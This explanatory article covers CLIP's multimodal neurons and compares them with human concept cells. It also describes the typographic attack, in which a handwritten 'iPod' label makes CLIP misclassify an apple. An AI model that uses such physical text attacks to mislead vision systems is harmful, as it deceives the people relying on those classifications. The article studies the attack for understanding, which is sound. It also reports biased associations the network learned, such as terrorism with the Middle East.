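# Multimodal neurons and typographic attacks in CLIP: do they show humanlike or nonhuman concepts?

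## What is CLIP and what was found inside it?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a neural network that OpenAI released in January 2021. It scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. In March 2021 a group at OpenAI reported that some units in the network respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. It also reported that a handwritten label on an object can make CLIP name the word on the label instead of the object. Researchers have since disagreed about whether these findings show something like a human concept or a confusion that no literate person would have.

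### Training

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it, so nobody had to label the images by hand. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, more than 25,000 workers had sorted 14 million images into 22,000 categories.

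OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, describes the training task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets came with a given image. In practice, the computer takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, which fills an N-by-N table. N of the entries belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to false ones. The loss, the number that training reduces, is low when each true pair scores well above the false pairs in its row and column. Each training step adjusts both encoders slightly, so that the arrows of true pairs turn towards each other and those of false pairs turn apart.

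The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the image embedding and v is the text embedding. The dot product u · v is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … over all the positions in the lists, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u, the square root of u₁² + u₂² + …. The cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in u would not change the cosine similarity, because it depends only on the arrows' directions.

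This task doesn't specify which part of a picture to use, so the network can lower its loss by using anything in the pixels that helps pick out the right text, including writing. OpenAI found that CLIP had learned to read to some extent, which standard ImageNet models do not do. Its reading was uneven, and on a standard set of handwritten digits it got 88 percent right, compared with 99.75 percent for people.

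Other groups soon built models of the same type, called contrastive encoders. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction trained on public data. It is not fully independent of the original, because the makers of its two-billion-pair dataset used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the pairs, according to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023). A quirk found in both models is therefore weaker evidence than two independent observations would be. Google's SigLIP uses a different loss. CLIP's loss compares the candidate texts for each image against one another, whereas SigLIP's, as *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) explains, treats each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

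### Zero-shot classification

CLIP can classify pictures using only a matching score. The user writes the candidate labels as short captions, the text encoder embeds them, and CLIP picks the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the network has not been trained on that set of labels. Suppose the picture shows an apple and the user offers three labels. The numbers in this example are invented.

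| Label | Cosine similarity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of an apple | 0.27 | 84.4% |
| a photo of an iPod | 0.25 | 11.4% |
| a photo of a dog | 0.24 | 4.2% |

The shares come from a formula called softmax. CLIP multiplies each similarity by a factor learned in training (100 in this example), raises e to the result, and divides by the sum over all labels. The iPod's similarity is 0.02 lower than the apple's, so its weight relative to the apple is e⁻², or 0.135. The dog's is e⁻³, or 0.050. The apple's share is then 1/1.185, or 0.844. Training uses the same calculation, and the loss for an image is the negative natural logarithm of the true caption's share. For this image, the loss would be about 0.17 if the apple caption were the true one and about 3.17 if the dog caption were.

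Small differences in similarity thus become large differences in the answer, and a shift of 0.03 in one row of the table would be enough to give the iPod label the largest share. The shares also add up to 100 percent over whatever labels the user supplies, so CLIP can answer "an apple with a note stuck to it" only if that caption is on the list.

On ImageNet's thousand-category test, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 learned from. But CLIP did little better than chance at counting the objects in a picture. Its accuracy also depends on how the labels are worded. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, measured 56.7 percent on ImageNet for one of the smaller CLIP models with plain labels and 63.4 percent with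 tuned wording.

### Inside the image encoder

A neuron in a network of this kind multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run many images through the network and look at those that produce the highest activations.

OpenAI built CLIP with two kinds of image encoder. One is a ResNet, a convolutional network in which small filters slide across the picture. A neuron in an early layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine neighbouring results until a neuron near the end depends on most of the image. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The neurons OpenAI reported on in March 2021 are in the last convolutional layer of these networks,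 and the group did most of its work on a mid-sized one, RN50x4.

The other kind is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced shortly before CLIP in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the picture into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every other position and brings in a weighted mix of their information. The large version has 24 layers with 16 heads each. An attention head can link opposite corners of the picture in the first layer, whereas a convolution reaches only a pixel's neighbours.

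The sequence contains one more position, the class token, which corresponds to no patch. It starts as the same learned vector for every picture and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) illustrates this with a picture of a cat, where the class token attends to the patches that hold the head, the tail and the whiskers. CLIP computes the image embedding from the class token's final state alone. If a word in the corner of a photograph changes the answer, its influence must have passed through attention heads into that position, so researchers can look for it there.

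Researchers often study a network with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes only a weighted sum for each class. They leave the network unchanged and train the probe on its activations for many images. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, though the network itself may not use it. OpenAI turned sentences from film reviews into images of text and trained a linear probe on CLIP's representations of those images to separate favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. The probe did as well as a simple language model that had received the sentences as text, so the image encoder had captured something of what the sentences meant as well as the shapes of the letters.

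### Generative vision-language models

CLIP does not generate text, but most of the generative vision-language models that answer questions about photographs contain an image encoder of its type. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The simplest case is LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It uses CLIP's vision transformer and multiplies the output by a single trainable matrix, which converts the vector for each image patch into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image as a sequence of extra "words" alongside the question.

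Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used a similar method to build 210 models from 70 encoders and three language models. They first trained only the part connecting the encoder to the language model, then trained that part and the language model together. They stress that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. A survey, *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), lists CLIP and SigLIP among the three most popular vision encoders.

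A few recent models have no separate encoder and feed patches of pixels straight into the language model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied two of them in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. In one, Google's Gemma-4 12B, the early layers had in effect become an encoder. The internal representation of a picture stayed almost the same through the first 12 of 48 layers, whether the picture came with a matching caption, a wrong caption or no caption.

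CLIP is a dual encoder, which processes each input independently and compares only the results (*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, 2026). A picture's embedding is therefore the same whatever labels the user offers, and the image encoder cannot receive an instruction to ignore misleading writing in the picture. LLaVA's language model receives the patches separately, together with the question, and can mention both the fruit and the note in its reply. It can therefore keep a word and an object apart, though it will not necessarily do so.

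### The two findings of March 2021

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (*Distill*, 2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues described neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to one subject across very different kinds of picture. They called these multimodal neurons. The best-known example responds to photographs of spiders, to an image of the word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. The text is always writing inside the picture, and CLIP's text encoder plays no part in the response. Earlier image classifiers had neurons for faces or dogs, but a generic person detector that the group used for comparison hardly reacted to drawn faces or to text.

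The same article reported the typographic attack. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the network was learning to read. Once it was clear that CLIP was using writing to classify images, he suggested trying to fool it that way. His colleagues put false labels on ordinary objects, and CLIP classified an apple with a piece of paper reading "iPod" in front of it as an iPod. In terms of the table above, the paper moves the image embedding towards the text embedding of "a photo of an iPod", far enough to change which label matches best. Earlier methods of fooling image classifiers mostly required a computer to work out a special pattern of pixels, but this attack can be done with pen and paper.

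### The dispute

Both sides accept the observations. When OpenAI announced them, it compared the Spider-Man neuron to the "Halle Berry" neuron, one of the concept cells that neuroscientists have recorded in the human medial temporal lobe. These cells respond to a particular person in photographs, in sketches and as a written name. OpenAI took the resemblance as a clue to "a common mechanism of both synthetic and natural vision systems", namely abstraction. On this view, the mislabelled apple is a side effect of abstraction, because a neuron general enough to cover both the literal and the iconic form of a subject will fire for either. OpenAI discussed the resulting errors under the heading "fallacies of abstraction".

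Materzyńska and colleagues contrast CLIP with people, who, they write, "would never confuse an object with a written word". They describe CLIP as entangling the two, which ought to be separate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, was blunter. His 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, counts CLIP's mistake with the apple among the "stupid errors" that such systems often make.

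The comparison with concept cells supports OpenAI's view less strongly than it first appears to, and the error likewise gives the critics less support. A person whose neuron fires for the written name "Halle Berry" does not mistake the name for the actress, so a shared response to word and thing cannot by itself cause the error. The *Distill* article, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, was more cautious than OpenAI's announcement. It avoids the term "concept neurons" because it might lead people to overinterpret the units, and compares them instead to topic features, the components of a language model that become active for anything on a given subject. A topic detector would account for both the shared response and the error, because it would respond to a spider and to the word "spider" without recording which was in the picture. People clearly keep track of that difference,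 but studying the neurons alone cannot settle whether CLIP does so elsewhere in the network.

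## When does a neuron's response show a concept?

OpenAI compared the Spider-Man neuron to human concept cells because both meet the same two criteria, which Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) call selectivity and invariance in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*. A selective cell responds to one subject and little else, and an invariant cell responds to that subject in any form, such as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) go further than OpenAI in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, describing CLIP as having concept cells of its own.

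The neuroscientist Jerzy Konorski proposed neurons of this kind, which he called "gnostic cells", in the 1960s, before there was evidence for them. About two years later, Jerome Lettvin told a joke about a neurosurgeon who deleted concepts from a patient's memory by destroying the cells responsible for them. That joke is the source of the term "grandmother cell", which means a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother.

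### The Halle Berry cell

The first strong evidence came from eight people with severe epilepsy. Their surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, choosing the positions on medical grounds alone. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up the firing of nearby cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units this way, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were small groups whose signals they could not separate.

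In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to show whether it contained a human face. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each subject whose picture had made at least one unit respond. They counted a response only if the unit's firing between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared exceeded its resting average by five standard deviations.

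By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to 2.8 percent of the pictures. To measure invariance, the researchers scored how well a unit's firing separated the pictures of one subject from all the others. The score, the area under a ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of the subject produces more firing than a randomly chosen picture of anything else. A score of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. The researchers counted 51 units as invariant because their scores were higher than those for 99 randomly assembled groups of pictures.

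One neuron fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston alone and weakly or not at all for the other 80 pictures, which gave it a score of 1.00. Those other pictures included photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt, for which the neuron did not fire, so the score measures how well it picked out photographs of Aniston alone, not photographs of her in general.

The Halle Berry cell, in another patient's right hippocampus, had a score of 0.99. It fired for photographs of the actress, a drawing of her and photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. It also fired for the letters "Halle Berry". Quian Quiroga told Scientific American that the neuron was responding to "the abstract concept of Halle Berry".

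The written name is the most important item on that list. A good detector of facial features could respond to both a photograph and a drawing of a face, but the letters of a name look nothing like a face. The researchers showed names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units fired selectively for both an individual and the matching name.

Another unit fired for the Sydney Opera House, for the words "Sydney Opera" and for the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The unit's response to the temple therefore matched what the patient thought the building was, but a visual resemblance between the buildings could explain both the mistake and the response.

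### Voices, smells and memories

In 2009 Quian Quiroga and three colleagues added spoken names to the test in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*. Roy (2013) quotes two of their cases in *An extension of the localist representation theory*. A hippocampal neuron fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fired for pictures of Saddam Hussein, for his written name and for a computer voice saying it. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the word "banana".

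These are single examples, so they don't show how common such cells are. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of these units, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures in the experiment, and only 86 of those 314, or 27 percent, also responded to the written name. The share was 43 percent in the amygdala, 32 percent in the hippocampus and 12 percent in the parahippocampal cortex, an area that responds strongly to places.

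The patients in that study also learned a short story built from the pictures and then retold it from memory. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more when a patient recalled the cells' preferred subject than when the patient recalled another one. The increase came in the five seconds before the picture reappeared on the screen, so nothing visible could have caused it. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) review another experiment, in which a pronoun was enough to reactivate the hippocampal cells for the person it referred to.

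Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, also recorded neurons while patients read about the same person in two different stories. One patient read about meeting Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, and about meeting him in quite different circumstances. Of 33 units that responded to a particular person or place, only one fired differently in the two stories. A statistical decoder using the activity of all the recorded units identified the person or place in 84 percent of trials. It identified the story in 46 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

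The brain registers a picture's content and its context largely with different neurons. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) asked patients to compare two pictures according to a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". Of 3,109 neurons, 597 fired differently for different pictures, and 524 of those fired the same way whatever the question. Another 127 varied with the question but showed no general preference for any picture. Only 50 responded to a specific combination of picture and question.

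### How selective are the cells?

A person knows many thousands of people, places and things, but a half-hour recording session can test only about a hundred. If each cell responded to a single subject, the chance of finding that subject among a hundred pictures would be tiny, yet Quian Quiroga and colleagues found matches repeatedly. They concluded in 2005 that each cell probably responds to several subjects, and they declined to call the cells grandmother cells. Roy disagrees and argues that grandmother cells are widespread in the brain.

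Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, put numbers on the problem. They took published counts for 1,194 units in the hippocampus and asked how many of about 97 pictures each unit had responded to. Suppose every cell has the same probability a of responding to any given picture. The chance that it responds to exactly k out of S pictures is then

P(k) = C(S, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ˢ⁻ᵏ

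where C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from S. No single value of a fits the data. Magyar and Collins therefore allowed two populations, in which a fraction f of the cells responds with probability b and the rest with a much smaller probability a:

P(k) = (1 − f) C(S, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ˢ⁻ᵏ + f C(S, k) bᵏ (1 − b)ˢ⁻ᵏ

The best fit for the hippocampus has f at about 6 percent (the paper's abstract gives 7), b at 2.6 percent and a at 0.1 percent. With these rounded values, the two models predict the following numbers of units.

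| Pictures that a unit responded to | Recorded | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,019 | about 928 | about 1,024 |
| one | 113 | about 235 | about 113 |
| two or more | 62 | about 32 | about 57 |

In the two-population model, a typical cell responds to 0.1 percent of pictures and has a 90 percent chance of responding to none in a session. The readily responding cells are only 6 percent of the total, but they make up almost 40 percent of the cells that respond at all and about 90 percent of those that respond to more than one picture. Published examples are therefore a heavily biased sample of hippocampal cells. The model also fits data from the entorhinal cortex well, but it fits data from the parahippocampal cortex badly. When Magyar and Collins allowed for units that contain two neurons, the readily responding share in the hippocampus fell to 4 percent and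 the typical cell's response rate fell to 0.06 percent.

Even a rate of 0.06 percent is too high for a grandmother cell. The fraction of stimuli that trigger a cell should equal the number of concepts active at one time, multiplied by the number of concepts each cell responds to and divided by the number of concepts the person has. If a person has a million concepts, the first two numbers must multiply to about 600. Each cell would then respond to 600 concepts if only one is active at a time, or 60 if ten are. The million is a guess, but a much lower estimate of 30,000 recognisable objects still gives a product of 18.

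Some of the extra subjects have been identified, and they are often associated with the original one. The Aniston cell was later found to fire for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not for the rest of the cast. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that fired for Mr. T, his written name and Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone. Both actors played opponents of Stallone's character in the *Rocky* films. Another cell responded to an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!*. Such links can form within hours if an experimenter repeatedly pairs two pictures. In *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (2018), Rey, De Falco and colleagues found that when a neuron responded to several stimuli, they were usually associated with one another.

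Magyar and Collins therefore suggest that the Aniston cell may represent a memory in which she appears, such as an episode of the programme, rather than Aniston herself. Either her face or her name could bring back that memory, so a cell representing it would respond to both, and the invariance test cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

A rival account is that the cells respond to appearance. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) concludes from recordings of 3,173 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus that a cell responds to whatever falls within one region of a space of high-level visual features. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject a similar claim about faces. They object that the experiment behind it showed each face only once, that it counted responses just two standard deviations above baseline, and that the cells fired too late to be part of visual perception.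 Responses to written names are also hard to explain by appearance, unless the feature space somehow places the name "Halle Berry" near her face. The account may still be right about many of the 73 percent of picture-selective cells that did not respond to names in Niediek and colleagues' study.

### Can there be a concept without invariance?

A child who cannot read has a concept of a spider, even though no cell in the child's brain responds to the written word. The full test, which includes writing, is therefore too strict. It would be fairer to require invariance only across the forms in which a person can recognise the subject.

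Even then, the invariance need not belong to a single cell. A concept could consist of a pattern across thousands of neurons, none of which is invariant by itself. People also don't need the particular cells that Quian Quiroga and colleagues found in the medial temporal lobe to have concepts. Surgeons removed this region from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. He could form no new memories afterwards, but he performed much like other people on tests of perception and general knowledge, and researchers later traced his subtle deficits to damage outside the region.

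People lose concepts when disease destroys the anterior temporal lobe. Few researchers have recorded single neurons there, so nobody knows whether it contains invariant cells. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024) reports neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to particular word meanings, but the patients heard speech and were not shown pictures of the same things.

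H.M.'s case suggests that concept cells help people remember things they already have concepts of. That fits the cells' activity during recall and their timing, since they start to fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears.

### Would a lookup table pass?

A table could list every photograph of Halle Berry, every drawing of her and every printed form of her name, and give each entry the same label, say 17. Label 17 would be perfectly selective and invariant. But the table would contain no information about Berry, such as that she is a person or an actress, and could not use such information if it did. Selectivity and invariance are therefore not sufficient for having a concept.

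A table fails on any photograph it doesn't already list, whereas the human cells responded to a variety of pictures. But a slightly better machine could handle new photographs too. It could have one program that recognises Berry's face and another that reads text, both connected to a lamp that lights up if either finds a match. The lamp would respond correctly to new photographs and new handwriting, even though the two programs share nothing except the lamp.

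Animal experiments show that real neurons can link stimuli in a similarly arbitrary way. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* describes monkeys that learned to match a tone with a colour. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex responded selectively to the tone, and most of these also responded to colours according to the rule the monkeys had learned. These cells respond across two senses, even though the tone and the colour are not forms of the same thing.

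Some of the human evidence is harder to imitate. The word "she" refers to different people in different sentences, so no fixed table can assign it the right label. If a pronoun reactivates the cell for the right person, the brain must first have worked out whom it refers to. The activity during recall shows that people can use the representation when the thing is absent. Both findings are better evidence of a concept than the match between a face and a name, because they concern how the rest of the brain uses the cell, but they are still correlations. In its account of the 2026 study of content and context, the University of Bonn says an important next step is to deliberately disrupt the interaction between the two groups of neurons.

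### Keeping the name apart from the person

Suppose the Halle Berry cell fires in exactly the same way for her photograph and her written name. A part of the brain that received only this cell's output could not distinguish the two. But the patient can, so something else in the brain must carry information about whether the patient saw a face or a word.

A cell that responds to both a person's face and their name might still carry some information about which one was shown. The test requires only that the response to each format reach a threshold, so a cell could pass while firing somewhat more strongly or sooner for the face than for the name. Other cells are more likely to carry this information. In Niediek and colleagues' study, 228 of the 314 selective units responded to a picture but not measurably to its name, so the activity of the whole group would differ between pictures and names.

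Areas that process images earlier also preserve such differences. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, note that neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which sends signals to the medial temporal lobe, respond differently enough to different images that an observer could tell from the responses which image was present. The visual word form area specialises in written words, but Wang, Dubarry and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations*, found that it contains neural populations for spoken as well as written language.

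Bausch and colleagues' results suggest how the brain could combine the two kinds of information. One population of neurons represents the subject, another represents the circumstances, and together they specify both. Format could work the same way, with one group of cells signalling "Halle Berry" and another signalling "written word". That is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied the question but only used pictures. None of these studies tried to find where the patients' brains recorded the difference between a word and a thing.

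People can recognise things without concept cells, as the patient H.M. did after losing the brain region that contains them. CLIP's multimodal neurons, by contrast, feed directly into the image embedding that CLIP uses to choose a label.

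## What do CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to?

The Spider-Man neuron is one of 2,560 in the last convolutional layer of the CLIP model RN50x4. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues describe what many other neurons respond to, in that model and three others. Some respond to a particular person, others to a country, an emotion, a religion, a holiday, a brand or a style of art. One neuron responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

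The group also examined an experimental predecessor of CLIP that learned by generating text instead of matching it to images. Its features seemed similar to CLIP's, so such features probably don't depend on the contrastive loss.

### How the researchers studied a neuron

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. But a neuron's top images may share several features, and the collection may lack the image needed to determine which ones activate the neuron.

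Feature visualisation makes a new picture instead. The computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, alters the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. If a neuron responds to both faces and words, the result tends to be a jumble of the two or to show only one. The group therefore developed a version that steers the picture towards a chosen theme. They trained a linear probe on an earlier layer to separate images of the theme, such as faces, from ordinary images, and then searched for the picture x that maximises

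f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f(g(x)) is the neuron's activation, and w is the list of the probe's weights. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of each earlier activation on the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term rewards only those signs of the theme that help activate the neuron. When the theme is faces, the image generated for the shock neuron is a wide-eyed face.

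To test for reading, the researchers turned English dictionary words into images and ranked them by how strongly they activated each neuron.

These three methods reveal only what a neuron responds to most. To study weaker responses, the group divided a neuron's range of activations into equal intervals and took the same number of images from each. They had to run millions of images through the network to find enough for the extremes. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The charts show, for example, what share of the images at a given activation concern Donald Trump. They don't show what share of all Trump images the neuron misses, because missed images would be lost among the huge number with activations near zero.

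The group also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the layer. They judged 76 percent to be interpretable, meaning that they could say what the neuron responded to. Another 18 percent were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and the researchers could make no sense of the remaining 6 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 76 percent figure runs from 64 to 88 percent. That figure also doesn't show how many neurons are multimodal, since a neuron that responds only to photographs of dogs would count as interpretable.

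### People

The Spider-Man neuron responds to spiders, Spider-Man, his alter ego Peter Parker, and heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films.

Donald Trump is the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They suspect this is because OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron. The Trump neuron responds to photographs, effigies and caricatures of him, and to political messages such as "Make America Great Again" on a hat.

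The researchers labelled about 650 images for this neuron. Of those that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 percent were related to Trump. Strong activations are much more common in CLIP than a bell curve would predict, under which 30 standard deviations would be practically impossible.

The Trump neuron fires more weakly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, than for Trump himself. To compare people fairly, the researchers searched for photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone and took the median activation for each. The results roughly matched their own sense of how closely each person was associated with Trump. They describe such a neuron as a landscape of associations, with the person as the tallest peak.

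Some pictures push the activation below zero, including those of the rapper Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the group also tested the top ten search results for each subject. These reliably gave activations about three to six standard deviations below zero.

Goh and colleagues suggest that pictures like these are, in a very abstract sense, the neuron's opposites. But the network makes little use of this opposition, because the last step in the layer replaces every negative value with zero. The neuron therefore outputs zero for a rainbow flag, as it does for any other picture that doesn't activate it.

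CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Pence. CLIP has no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but a neuron for the television series *Friends* fires for her. These associations resemble those of human concept cells.

### Places and emotions

About 4 percent of the neurons in RN50x4 respond to a region of the world, or up to 8 percent on a looser definition. The cues can include place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and the faces of the region's most common ethnic group. Many also respond to their region on an unlabeled world map.

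CLIP has neurons for regions ranging from the Northern Hemisphere to the west coast of the United States. A neuron for a larger region often does not fire when a more specific one does. For instance, the general United States neuron does not usually respond to the names of American cities, though the Europe neuron does respond to the names of European cities.

A region neuron can respond to different kinds of images at different strengths. The researchers labelled more than 400 images for a neuron whose strongest word is "Ghana". The highest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but the much more common medium activations were mostly related to ethnicity. The researchers think this is because a flag is rare but strong evidence of a place, while a person's appearance is weak evidence that is present in almost every photograph of people. The word "Ghana"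 and a dark-skinned face activate the same neuron to different degrees, as they would if the neuron were detecting evidence of a place.

Dozens of neurons respond to emotions. One for happiness fires for smiles and for the word "joy", and one for surprise fires for "OMG!" and for surprised faces that are mostly hidden. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so the group investigated how the network represents the rest. They approximated the match between an image and a text as

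score = xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where x lists the activations of the last layer's neurons, t is the text embedding and W is a matrix of weights. For a sentence such as "I am feeling bored", the product Wt gives every neuron a weight, and the largest weights show which neurons count most towards a match. The formula ignores where things are in the picture. The researchers therefore checked their results by artificially raising the top neuron's activation on a blank image, and the match with the emotion word rose as expected.

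By this analysis, boredom is roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy", and jealousy is "success" plus "grumpy". The raw results were less neat, because the researchers removed neurons that respond to fragments of text by hand. Other combinations look like stereotypes. A neuron for overweight people contributes to "confident", and one for Asian culture contributes to "pressured". OpenAI also reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. Such links may help CLIP pick the right caption for an image from the web, but they are not part of what the words mean.

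### Shared spellings and missing concepts

Some neurons respond to subjects that have little in common except their spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Others respond to both Christmas and "ass", or to both actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" and suggest that they might be left over from a stage of training when the network could not yet distinguish the words. They could not rule out coincidence, since a network with thousands of neurons will contain some odd pairings by chance.

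Another neuron responds to angels, to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Angels don't look like the outline of California, so the city's name probably links them. If so, a connection between words also affects how the neuron responds to pictures that contain no words.

A few neurons respond to letters rather than meanings. For example, a neuron that detects "-ing" has an activation that depends roughly on how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a piece of text into "-ing".

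CLIP's reading is also mostly limited to the Latin alphabet. A "positivity" neuron responds to "thank you", "merci", "danke", "gracias" and the Indonesian word "selamat", although OpenAI had filtered the training text to be English. CLIP can recognise text as Arabic, Chinese or Japanese, and the neuron for the corresponding region fires, but the researchers found no case in which a word in one of these scripts activated a neuron for its meaning. Many people can likewise recognise Chinese writing without being able to read it, so this is more a limit on CLIP's reading than evidence about its concepts.

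The lack of a San Francisco neuron is more of a problem for equating neurons with concepts. When researchers at OpenAI ran their own photographs through CLIP, it could often recognise that a picture came from San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood. Yet they found no neuron for the city, and its representation did not break down neatly into neurons for, say, "California" and "city". They concluded that the information must be spread across the activations in some other form, perhaps as a direction, which is a particular weighted mixture of many neurons.

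Combinations of neurons carry much information. The group trained a classifier to sort images into ImageNet's thousand categories using an average of only three neurons per category. The correct category was among its top five guesses for 56.4 percent of images, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5 percent expected from random guessing. Many of the useful neurons represented broader categories, such as birds, dogs or string instruments.

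The group prefers to compare these neurons to a language model's topic features, which fits the conjoined neurons and the weak responses to associates better than the term "concept neuron" does. The comparison also suggests why the neurons exist. A network that learns from text usually develops topic features. Since CLIP's two encoders have to produce matching embeddings, either the text encoder must lose its topic features or the image encoder must develop visual versions of them. Goh and colleagues call the second outcome "inverse grounding". The text shapes how the network organises pictures, whereas researchers usually hope that pictures will connect a language model's words to the world.

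### Words as images

The neurons also make it possible to compare words by using the image encoder alone. The group rendered each word as an image, recorded the neurons' activations and subtracted the average over images of 10,000 English words:

E(w) = a(w) − ā

Here a(w) is the list of activations for the image of word w, and ā is the average list. The result, E(w), is an image-based word embedding.

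The subtraction matters because all these images show black text on a white background and so produce very similar activations. "Terrorism" and "Muslim", for example, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 before subtraction. After subtraction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" have a similarity of 0.52, which is still the highest the group observed between "Terrorist" and any word that does not contain "terror".

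A simple model shows how large the common part must be. Suppose that every word's activations consist of a shared part of length s and a specific part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the specific parts of two words have cosine similarity c, the similarity of the full lists is

(s² + c) / (s² + 1)

If we treat the two pairs of words as equivalent, c is 0.52 and the whole expression is 0.98, so s² is 23 and s is about 4.8. The shared part would then be nearly five times as long as the part that distinguishes one word from another.

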